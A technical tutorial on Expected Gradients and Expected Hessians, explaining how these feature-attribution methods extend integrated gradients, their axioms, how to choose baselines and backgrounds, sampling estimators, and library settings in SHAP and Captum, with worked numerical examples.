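# Expected Gradients and Expected Hessians: attributing a neural network's prediction to features and pairs of features

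## What attributions, baselines and interactions are

Expected Gradients and Expected Hessians explain a single prediction of a trained neural network. Expected Gradients gives each input feature a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction, and Expected Hessians gives such a score to each pair of features. Both methods compare the prediction with the network's output on many other examples, usually the training data, and compute their scores from the network's derivatives. They extend integrated gradients, an older method that compares the prediction with the output on a single reference input.

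### The network as a function

These methods treat a network as a function f that takes d numbers and returns one number. The d inputs are the features, such as pixel intensities, a patient's laboratory values, or the coordinates of the vectors that represent words. A classifier returns one score per class, so the user has to choose a class and the form of its score. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, which is the raw score before the network turns its scores into probabilities. Other authors explain the probability. The two choices give different numbers for the same network. A feature attribution for the explained input x is a list of d numbers, one per feature.

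The gradient of f is the list of its d slopes. Slope i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the others stay fixed. The Hessian is the d-by-d table of second derivatives. Its entry for features i and j is the rate at which slope i changes as feature j changes. For f = x₁·x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), and the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so raising x₂ by one unit raises the slope in x₁ by one.

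### Saturation

In a linear model, people often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value and treat the product as that feature's contribution. The analogous product for a network, slope times value, fails wherever the output has flattened out, which is called saturation.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u for positive u and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no credit to x, the only feature, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Large image classifiers behave in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots one such network's score for the correct class as a reference image gradually turns into the real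 photograph. The score rises sharply early on and then barely changes.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to collect slopes along the whole way to x instead of at x alone. One picks a baseline x′, draws a straight line from x′ to x, and averages the gradient along it:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The number α is the position on the line, 0 at the baseline and 1 at the explained input. The integral is therefore the average slope in feature i along the line. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. It comes from the chain rule, which gives the output's rate of change with α as Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrated gradients (IG) scores each feature by integrating its own term of that sum from 0 to 1. The integral of the whole sum is f(x) − f(x′), so the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

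In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

For f = x₁·x₂ with the baseline at zero, the input at position α is (αx₁, αx₂), and the slope in x₁ is αx₂. The average slope is x₂/2. Multiplying it by the distance x₁ gives x₁ a score of x₁x₂/2, and the same steps give x₂ an equal score. At x = (3, 4), the output is 12 and each feature receives 6.

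The split is even because the exponents are equal. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the example of (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂), where IG assigns 100/101 of the rise to the first feature and 1/101 to the second, in proportion to their exponents. The Shapley value, a rival rule from game theory, gives each feature half. The paper also proves that, within the class of attributions it studies, IG is the only method that splits such products in proportion to the exponents and satisfies a continuity condition.

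The formula requires a gradient at nearly every point of the path. This condition is mild, but it can fail. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The path between them follows the line x₁ = x₂, where the function has no gradient.

### The axioms

Attributions are hard to test because a strange score may come from the model's behavior rather than a flaw in the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from properties that any reasonable method should have.

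Completeness, derived above, requires that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). It implies sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structures differ. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry requires that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes f and their values equal each other in both the input and the baseline.

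Papers differ in which axiom they call "sensitivity". Sundararajan and colleagues have a second sensitivity axiom, (b), under which a feature that f does not depend on gets zero attribution. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Expected Gradients, uses "sensitivity" without a letter for version (b). The later paper on Hessians uses it for the first version.

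Only methods that integrate the gradient along some path satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) together, and among single paths only the straight line, which IG uses, also preserves symmetry. If averages over several paths are allowed, other methods also qualify, including the Shapley value. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), IG attributes the entire change of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". That seems right, and it also applies to Expected Gradients, which averages over many paths.

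*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves that the averaged method keeps the axioms in a modified form. The scores sum to the prediction minus the mean output over the baselines. Symmetry also requires that swapping the two features leave the distribution of baselines unchanged. Without this condition, symmetry can fail even for f = x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 1), with baselines that average 0 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, the scores are 1 and 0.5.

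### What a baseline stands for

When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. In attribution, the baseline is the input that represents the cause's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and on which the network's score is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition or a vector of zeros for text. A near-zero score is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed distortion can have a zero score for "elephant", and attributions measured against it would partly reflect the distortion.

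It is hard to find a baseline with no signal. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, so with a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets zero credit, whatever the gradient. But black pixels may matter to the prediction, as in a picture of a killer whale. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is zero and the baseline is all zeros, the reading gets no credit for the high predicted risk.

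The method is defensible here only if the baseline value means that the feature is missing, since a missing feature should get no attribution. A blood sugar of zero does not mean that, and in many tabular datasets no single value does.

The choice of baseline also changes scores that are not zero. Take f = x₁·x₂ at (3, 4) again, but start from the baseline (1, 1). The output rises from 1 to 12, and IG splits the 11 into 5 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, where the zero baseline gave 6 and 6. Both splits are valid, but they explain changes from different starting points. Expected Gradients averages over baselines from a background distribution D, so that no single value defines absence. The user must then choose D, and Sarpong and Commey state that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

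### Interactions

Two features interact in f when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In *Function Trees*, Friedman (2024) fitted a model to 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington and found that the largest two-feature interaction was between the hour and whether the day was a working day. Rentals drop sharply from eight in the morning and stay low until five on working days but not on other days, so a curve for the hour alone cannot describe both patterns.

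Features i and j do not interact if f can be written as a sum of two functions, one without xᵢ and the other without xⱼ. For a smooth f, this means the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero everywhere, so the Hessian is the natural tool. This test does not work directly on ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Multiplication is the standard example of an interaction, but Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, stress that any function that cannot be split this way counts. Their examples include sin(x₁ + x₂) and the words "not" and "good" in a film review. A model whose logit is x₁ + x₂ has no interaction in the logit but has one in the probability, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

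Feature attributions do not reveal interactions. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG assigns ½ to each feature for both x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, though only the product contains an interaction. In the example with baseline (1, 1) and input (3, 4), changing x₁ alone raises the product from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Changing x₂ alone adds 3, and changing both adds 11, so 6 units come from changing the two together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a pure interaction using this calculation. IG adds half of the 6 to each separate gain, which produces its scores of 5 and 6. With a zero baseline, the separate gains are zero and all 12 units are interaction. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the baseline, just as an attribution does.

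Interaction is a property of the function, while correlation is a property of the data, in which two features tend to move together. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) give an example where exam points equal 4 for doing the homework plus 4 for studying at least ten hours, and the two features agree in 75% of cases. Either feature alone explains 9 units of the variance in points, but both together explain only 12, because they carry much of the same information. The features still don't interact, because the formula simply adds their contributions. Independent features can also interact. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) drew ten features independently of one another and made the outcome a sum of twenty pairwise interactions.

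Whether an interaction exists depends on f alone, as Friedman notes, but its measured size can also depend on the data. König and colleagues give an example with the same two correlated features, in which a student gets 7 points for doing either task or both and −1 for doing neither. The part of the score that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce has a variance of 3. If the features were independent, the variance would be 4.

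None of these quantities is a causal effect. A large score for blood sugar describes the model's output relative to a baseline, not what treatment would do to the patient.

### Where the two methods come from

Integrated gradients divides a prediction among features using a formula from economics, which Aumann and Shapley worked out in 1974 to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to neural networks in a 2017 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They acknowledged at the end of the paper that they had not addressed interactions between features.

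Tsang and colleagues trace the study of interactions to the factorial field experiments at Rothamsted in the 1840s and to Fisher's analysis of variance in the 1920s. Researchers were using mixed derivatives to find interactions in small neural networks by 2006.

Erion and colleagues introduced Expected Gradients in a 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2021. They wanted to penalise a network during training when its attributions looked wrong, for instance when neighbouring pixels had very different scores. Ordinary IG takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input, which is too many to repeat at every training step, and using several baselines would multiply that number. Expected Gradients treats the baseline and the position on the path as random and samples both at once. This reduces the computation enough to use the method during training, and it removes the need to choose one baseline.

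Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee addressed the missing interactions in a 2020 preprint and a 2021 journal article. If f is smooth enough, an IG score is itself a differentiable function of the input, so one can apply IG to that score to measure how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. They called the result Integrated Hessians. They demonstrated it on a network that computes XOR, where the output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. With a zero baseline, IG gives both features a score of zero whether both are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians distinguishes these two inputs. When both features are on, each has a score of 5.48 with itself and −5.48 with the other, so the four scores sum to zero.

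Expected Hessians comes from the same article and applies Expected Gradients to itself in the same way. Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians for every example in the main text and Expected Hessians only for some examples in the appendix.

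## Computing Expected Gradients

### From many integrals to one expectation

Suppose the background contains n examples. One could compute integrated gradients n times, using each example in turn as the baseline, and then average the n scores of each feature. That average is Expected Gradients (EG). For a general background distribution D with density p_D, the average becomes an integral over baselines:

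EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p_D(x′) dx′

Writing out IG puts a second integral inside the first:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα ] p_D(x′) dx′

Both integrals are averages. The outer one averages over baselines from D, and the inner one averages the slope over positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) does not depend on α, so it can move inside the inner average. This leaves a single average over two independent random choices, a baseline from D and a position from the uniform distribution U(0,1):

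EGᵢ(x) = E over x′∼D, α∼U(0,1) of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) ]

The symbol E stands for this average, or expectation. If D contains only one baseline, the formula reduces to IG. Erion and colleagues rearranged the integrals this way because integrating directly over a training distribution is intractable, but random sampling can estimate an expectation. The IG formula in the main text of their journal version mistakenly omits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so anyone writing code from the paper needs the formula in the methods section, which includes it.

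### The algorithm

1. Choose the output f to explain, the background and the number of draws k. Set a running total of zero for every feature.
2. Pick a baseline x′ at random from the background and a position α at random between 0 and 1.
3. Form the point p = x′ + α(x − x′).
4. Compute the gradient of f at p.
5. For every feature i, add (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(p) to its total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are k draws, with a new baseline and a new position each time.
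7. Divide every total by k.

One gradient computation gives the slopes for all features, so the method needs k gradients regardless of the number of features. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026), which compares attribution methods for banks' credit-loss forecasts, recommends keeping the random seed fixed and reporting the sampling error and the completeness gap.

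Each draw uses a single position α for all features. If each feature had its own α, the point p would leave the straight line, and the scores would no longer be guaranteed to add up correctly.

The gradient must also be taken with respect to p. If a program builds p from x and then differentiates with respect to x, the chain rule multiplies every slope by α, and the scores are wrong. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, avoids this by building p first and differentiating with respect to it.

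The network should be in the mode used for prediction. When Erion and colleagues computed attributions, they switched off dropout, which disables random units during training.

### An example with eight background points

In this example, the function is f = x₁·x₂ and the input to explain is x = (2, 1), where the output is 2. The background has eight points: (1, 1) three times, (−1, −1) three times, (1, −1) once and (−1, 1) once.

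The function is simple enough to compute IG exactly from each baseline. The slope in x₁ is the current value of x₂, which moves evenly from x′₂ to 1 along the path, so the average slope is (x′₂ + 1)/2. Multiplying this by the distance 2 − x′₁ gives x₁ a score of (2 − x′₁)(1 + x′₂)/2. The same steps give x₂ a score of (1 − x′₂)(2 + x′₁)/2.

| Baseline | Copies | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
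|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean of all eight | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

EG therefore gives each feature 0.75. No single baseline in the table gives this split. With the baseline (1, 1), all the credit goes to x₁, because x₂ is already 1 and does not change.

### Why one draw is already unbiased

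An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible random choices equals the exact value. An EG estimate from a single draw of a baseline and α is unbiased because averaging over α for a fixed baseline gives the IG score from that baseline, and averaging those scores over baselines gives EG. The mean of k draws has the same average as one draw, so increasing k reduces the spread of the estimates without changing their average.

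A single draw can still give contributions far from the exact EG scores, which are 0.75 each here. With the baseline (−1, −1) and α = 0.2, the point p is (−0.4, −0.6), and the gradient there is (−0.6, −0.4). The distances from the baseline to the input are 3 and 2, so the draw contributes −1.8 to x₁ and −0.8 to x₂. With the same baseline and α = 0.9, the contributions are 2.4 and 3.4. Averaged over all values of α, this baseline's contributions are 0 and 1, as in the table. During training, even one draw per example can be enough.

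The argument depends on drawing both a new baseline and a new α each time. If α were always 0.2, both scores would converge to 0 instead of 0.75, however many baselines one used. If the baseline were always (1, 1) and only α varied, the scores would converge to 1 and 0, the IG scores from that baseline.

Sampling noise also biases the absolute value of an estimated score upward, even though the estimate itself is unbiased. This inflates the average absolute scores that Erion and colleagues use to rank features over a whole dataset. For the baseline (−1, −1), the exact score of x₁ is 0, but the absolute value of one draw's contribution averages 1.5.

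### Completeness against the mean output

For each baseline, the IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Averaging both sides over the background gives

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

In the example, the scores sum to 1.5, which is the output 2 minus the mean output 0.5. An EG explanation therefore describes how far a prediction is above or below the model's average prediction on the background.

The mean output differs from the output at the mean input. The eight background points average to (0, 0), where f is 0. IG from that baseline gives each feature a score of 1, for a sum of 2, while the EG scores sum to 0.5 less. This difference is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ in the background, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The two features usually have the same sign there, so their product is positive on average, and EG deducts half of that average from each score.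 IG from (0, 0) compares the prediction with an input that is not in the background data.

Replacing the background with its mean is guaranteed to leave the scores unchanged only if the model is linear. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) makes the same point about DeepSHAP, a related method whose early version used the mean input as its only baseline. The paper shows that, to obtain one common form of Shapley values, one should compute attributions for each baseline separately and then average them.

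The true EG scores satisfy the equation for the sum exactly, but estimating them from a finite number of draws leaves a completeness gap. Measuring the gap requires the model's average output over all the background examples, which can be computed once and reused for every input being explained. In the main text of their journal article, Erion and colleagues loosely describe completeness as scores that sum to the output for a sample, but in the methods section they subtract the average output over the baselines.

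### Which axioms carry over

Most of the axioms still hold for EG because it is an average of IG scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* identifies which ones hold unchanged and which need to be restated for a distribution of baselines.

Implementation invariance holds because EG uses only the gradients of f, which are identical for two networks that compute the same function. A feature that f ignores has zero slope everywhere, so it gets exactly zero in every draw. Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their gradients. It also holds exactly for the estimates if the same draws are used for all the models. The scores also do not depend on units. If the model is adjusted to match, measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies the distance by 1.8 and divides the slope by 1.8, so their product is unchanged.

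Completeness takes the form above. Symmetry requires a background that is unchanged when the two features are swapped. Erion and colleagues list symmetry among the properties of EG without stating this condition. IG also satisfies an axiom that no score is negative if f never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. This axiom has no direct counterpart for EG, because EG uses many baselines and there is no single direction from them to the input.

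EG weakens the first sensitivity axiom the most. Under this axiom, a feature gets a non-zero score if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output changes. Take f(x) = x with the input 0 and two baselines, −1 and 1. IG gives the feature 1 from the first baseline and −1 from the second, so EG gives it 0, even though it is the model's only input and the output differs from both baseline outputs. Completeness still holds, since f(x) equals the mean baseline output. A zero in EG can thus mean that the model ignores the feature, or that the feature's value lies near the middle of the background values and its effects cancel.

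### Shapley values, Aumann-Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value divides the same total differently. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their values in x one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. These changes depend on the order of switching, so the method averages them over all orders. According to Mei and Lin, an exact calculation with d features takes up to 2ᵈ distinct model evaluations.

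The Aumann-Shapley value is the version of the Shapley value for quantities that can change gradually. It divides each feature's change into tiny steps and moves all features together, in proportion, along the straight line from x′ to x. Each feature's credit is the sum, over these steps, of the output's slope with respect to that feature times the feature's step, which is the IG formula. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) treats IG as equivalent to Aumann-Shapley cost sharing for continuous functions. EG is the average of Aumann-Shapley values over baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the corresponding versions of the ordinary Shapley value Baseline Shapley (for one baseline) and Random Baseline Shapley (for the average over baselines).

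| How the features change | One baseline | Average over a background |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, averaged over all orders | Baseline Shapley | Random Baseline Shapley |
| All together along the straight line | Integrated gradients | Expected Gradients |

The two rows can give different scores, as they did earlier for min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3). The scores differed there because the order-based method evaluates the function at the mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3), which are not on the straight line from the baseline to the input.

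SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that apply Shapley values to model predictions, and also a software library. According to the documentation for the library's current release (0.54.1, October 2026), EG approximates SHAP values under the assumptions that the model is approximately linear between each background example and the explained input, and that the features are independent.

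Whether the approximation requires independent features depends on which SHAP values one means. The calculation needs a value for each feature that is still switched off. Random Baseline Shapley takes that value from the background regardless of which features are already switched on. The other kind takes it only from examples that match x on the switched-on features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are mutually independent. Approximating the second kind therefore requires independence, while linearity is enough for Random Baseline Shapley.

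EG can agree with Random Baseline Shapley even when the model is not linear. In the eight-point example, the model is a product and the features are correlated, but both methods give 0.75 to each feature because they split a plain product of two features in the same way. For a network with thresholds or unequal exponents, they are not guaranteed to agree, so it is safer to treat EG as a separate method than as a fast way to compute SHAP values.

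### Names and library settings

The method has several names. The SHAP library's explainer for it is GradientExplainer, and Captum's version is GradientShap. In the R package innsight, *Expected Gradients* gives the formula above and adds that the method is also known as GradSHAP. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* calls it distributional IG. Captum cites the original 2017 SHAP paper, while innsight cites Erion and colleagues.

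The two main Python libraries use the same basic estimator with different settings:

| Setting | SHAP GradientExplainer | Captum GradientShap |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of draws | 200 | 5 |
| Default added noise | 0 | 0 |
| Argument for noise | local_smoothing | stdevs |
| Choice of output | all outputs, or the top few with ranked_outputs | target |
| Optional diagnostic | return_variances | return_convergence_delta |

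Two people who run "GradientSHAP" on the same model with default settings can therefore get results that differ greatly in reliability. Five draws cannot cover all eight points in the small example.

Noise often causes confusion. Captum's descriptions of the method include a step that adds random noise, but the default size of the noise is zero, so the step does nothing unless the user changes it. With noise, the path ends at a slightly altered copy of x, and the scores add up to the average output over the altered copies minus the mean output over the baselines. This is a smoothed variant of EG, and its scores can differ noticeably from those of EG.

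The introductory example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* shows how much using few draws and adding noise can change the scores. It runs GradientShap with four draws, noise with a standard deviation of 0.09, and baselines within a few thousandths of zero. With exact averaging and no noise, the scores would almost match those from IG with a zero baseline, which are −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01 for the first input. The example's GradientShap scores for that input are −0.15, −1.62 and −1.58.

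Captum's convergence deltas do not reveal this difference. They are at most about 0.04 in size in that example, because Captum compares each draw with the output at that draw's own noisy input and baseline. For the same reason, they do not reveal an unrepresentative set of baselines. If all five default draws in the eight-point example happened to be (1, 1), the deltas could average to zero while the scores summed to 1 instead of 1.5. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) minus the mean output over the whole background reveals both problems.

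Smaller settings also change the attributions. Captum's multiply_by_inputs option is on by default. Switching it off removes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and gives an average slope, which does not satisfy completeness. Captum draws the positions α with NumPy, so fixing only PyTorch's random seed does not make a run repeatable. In SHAP, the rseed argument sets the seed.

Older SHAP code also needs checking because version 0.45.0 changed the result for models with several outputs from a list to a single array, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Index 3 used to return the scores for output 3, but the array's first dimension is the examples, so the same index now returns the scores of example 3 for all outputs.

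### Logit or probability

The user chooses whether GradientExplainer explains logits or probabilities by passing in a model that ends before or after the final conversion to probabilities, because it has no setting for this. An image example in SHAP's documentation explains probabilities.

The scores are in the units of the chosen output, and one cannot convert them to another output's units afterwards. Suppose a two-class model gives logits of −4 and 0 for the two examples in a background. The mean logit is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12, but the mean of the two probabilities, 0.02 and 0.50, is 0.26. Explanations of the logit and of the probability therefore start from different reference levels and have different scales.

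Logits are usually a better default than probabilities as the output to explain. A probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so for confident predictions the gradient is almost zero at most draws, and a few draws contribute nearly all of the attribution. In a model with many classes, the probability of one class also depends on the logits of all the others, so a feature can raise it just by lowering another class's logit. To explain why the model scores class A above class B, one can attribute the difference between their logits. By linearity, the EG scores for this difference are the EG scores for A's logit minus those for B's.

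Explaining the predicted probability makes sense when people act on it directly, for example when a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds 20%. The attributions then sum to a difference in risk, which is easier to communicate than a difference in logits. Anyone reporting the results should state whether they explained the probability or the logit.

### Text and other discrete inputs

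EG needs inputs that can change gradually, but a language model receives each token (a word or piece of a word) as an integer index into a vocabulary. The number halfway between two indices is either the index of an unrelated token or not an index at all, and the model's output has no gradient with respect to an index. Captum's *FAQ* covers the gradient errors that such inputs cause.

The usual solution is to apply the method to the embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token, instead of to the tokens themselves. We convert the explained text and the background texts to embeddings, interpolate between them, and compute gradients with respect to the embedding coordinates, which gives one score per coordinate. Summing the scores over each token's coordinates gives one score per token and preserves completeness, because the total does not change.

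Both libraries can attribute to an inner layer. Captum does this with LayerGradientShap, while SHAP accepts a model and a layer as a pair and returns scores for the layer's input. To get scores for embeddings from SHAP, the user must name the layer after the embedding layer, because the embedding layer's input is the list of integers. Interpreto, a library for language models, has a *Gradient Shap* method that takes the model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

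Embeddings solve the technical problem, but the scores are still somewhat awkward to interpret. The points along the path are mixtures of word vectors that correspond to no text, and the network was not trained on such inputs. The texts must also have the same length, usually through padding, and the method then compares each token with the one at the same position in a background text. The score for the fourth word of a review therefore partly depends on which words come fourth in other reviews.

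A similar problem can arise with tabular data because, as Mei and Lin note, risk models often sort continuous quantities such as loan balances into brackets. The output then changes in jumps, with zero slope between them and an undefined slope at the boundaries. Suppose a model outputs 1 for balances above a threshold and 0 for balances below it. The slope is zero at every draw, so EG gives the balance no credit even when it moves the output from 0 to 1. The failure shows up as a completeness gap that more draws do not reduce. Mei and Lin suggest replacing the jumps with a differentiable approximation or using an ordinary Shapley value for the affected inputs.

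## Choosing the background and comparing with integrated gradients

Two people can run Expected Gradients (EG) on the same model and input, with many draws, and correctly get different scores because they chose different backgrounds. EG scores add up to the prediction minus the mean output over the background, so changing the background changes what the prediction is compared with. This complicates any test of EG against integrated gradients (IG), which compares the prediction with the output at a single baseline.

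### The background sets the question

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk, in percentage points, as 0.4 × (age − 20) plus 5 for smokers. A 70-year-old smoker has a predicted risk of 25. If patients in the training set have a mean age of 45 and one in five smokes, the mean prediction is 11. With the training set as the background, age gets 0.4 × 25 = 10 and smoking gets 5 × 0.8 = 4, which add up to 14, the difference between 25 and 11.

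If the background contains only 70-year-olds, with the same share of smokers, the mean prediction rises to 21, age gets 0, and smoking still gets 4. A doctor needs these scores to see what sets this patient apart from others of the same age, but needs the earlier scores of 10 for age and 4 for smoking to see why the patient's risk is higher than that of patients in general.

It is easier to choose a background after writing the question down:

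| Question | Background |
|---|---|
| Why this output rather than the average one? | The training set, or a sample of the people on whom the model is in use |
| Why is this output unusual for this group? | Members of the group |
| Why did the model reject this application rather than accept it? | Accepted applications |
| What in this scan points to disease? | Healthy versions of the same scan |
| Why does this output differ from the best guess without any details of the case? | Inputs with neutral predictions |
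| Why has the output changed since last month? | Last month's input alone |

### Training data, subgroups and random values

The training set is the usual choice of background. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* justifies this choice with the assumption, already made in supervised learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution. That distribution describes the values a feature could have when its actual value is unknown.

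The argument is weaker if the training set does not resemble the population on which people use the model. For example, developers of a model for a rare disease may balance the training set so that half the patients are ill. The mean output over that set is then far higher than over a clinic's patients, so the scores understate how unusual a high-risk prediction is. A sample of the clinic's patients would be a better background.

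An experiment in the same article illustrates the value of using real examples as the background. It used images of handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encoded the digit, from 0 for a zero to 255 for a nine. A network reached over 99% accuracy on these images, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. EG with the training set as background highlighted the patch. IG from a black image could not give the patch any credit in pictures of zeros, because the patch is black there too.

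Using a subgroup as the background narrows the question. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives the example of a newborn girl's predicted adult height, for which other girls are the natural comparison. Any feature that has the same value in the explained input and throughout the subgroup gets a score of exactly zero. That is correct for the narrower question, but a lender could hide the effect of postcode by using only applicants from the same postcode as the background. Analysts should therefore fix the subgroup before they look at the scores, and report it with them.

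Another option is to draw every feature independently and uniformly from its allowed range. This doesn't require the training data, which helps when the data are confidential, and it covers rare values as well as common ones. But the draws don't preserve any relationships between features. Uniform draws of height and weight include people who are 190 cm tall and weigh 40 kg, and uniform draws of pixels look like static. The mean output over such a background is the model's average output on unrealistic inputs, which is an odd reference level for an explanation. A single mistyped value in the data can also stretch a feature's range tenfold.

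One can also draw baselines by adding noise to the input being explained. The scores then account for the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output on slightly altered copies. They resemble the scores from one variant of SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. That variant takes gradients only at the noisy copies and multiplies each by the whole noisy image, whereas EG takes gradients all along the path from each noisy copy to the input and multiplies each by the noise alone.

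Janizek and colleagues do not always expect a distribution of baselines to help, especially where a single natural baseline is easy to define. If each feature records whether a patient takes a certain drug, a vector of zeros is a good baseline because zero means the drug is absent. Images have no such value. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids the blindness to one colour, but it favours edges and fine texture because smooth areas barely change when blurred. Another option is the image farthest from the original, with every pixel moved as far as its range allows, but it still contains much of the original's information.

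### Generated counterfactuals

In medical images, disease sometimes appears as the absence of something normal. For example, a doctor may diagnose a disorder of the oesophagus from missing pressure waves in a manometry, a recording of the pressure there. The diseased region then has low values, close to those of a black baseline, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) shrinks the attributions of the most important region almost to zero.

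Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose a baseline that looks like the same patient's scan without the disease. The baseline must be a plausible scan, lie close to the original, and give an almost neutral classifier output for the disease. One way they generate such counterfactuals is with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They adjust the code until the classifier classifies the rebuilt image as healthy. The other way doesn't use the classifier. It adds noise to the scan and removes it with a diffusion model guided towards healthy images.

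If the counterfactual differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, every other pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero. By completeness, the scores of the diseased pixels then sum to the whole difference in output. Real counterfactuals are imperfect, so Geiger and colleagues also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the error in the scores is at most a constant times the baseline's distance from the perfect counterfactual. This limits only the worst case, so a more distant baseline can still give more accurate scores on a particular scan.

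Because of the same factor, a feature that the generator leaves unchanged gets no credit, however much the classifier depends on it. A hospital's label in the corner of the scan could be such a feature. Counterfactual baselines are therefore more useful to a doctor who wants to locate disease than to an engineer who suspects that the model uses a shortcut.

Geiger and colleagues tested the baselines on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, all with masks that mark the diseased region. One of their measures is the share of the total attribution that falls outside the mask, where lower is better:

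| Baseline or background | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image (IG) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training images (EG) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 random healthy images (EG) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One random healthy image (IG) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the healthy images (IG) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| One autoencoder counterfactual (IG) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
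| 50 autoencoder counterfactuals (EG) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| One diffusion counterfactual (IG) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 50 diffusion counterfactuals (EG) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

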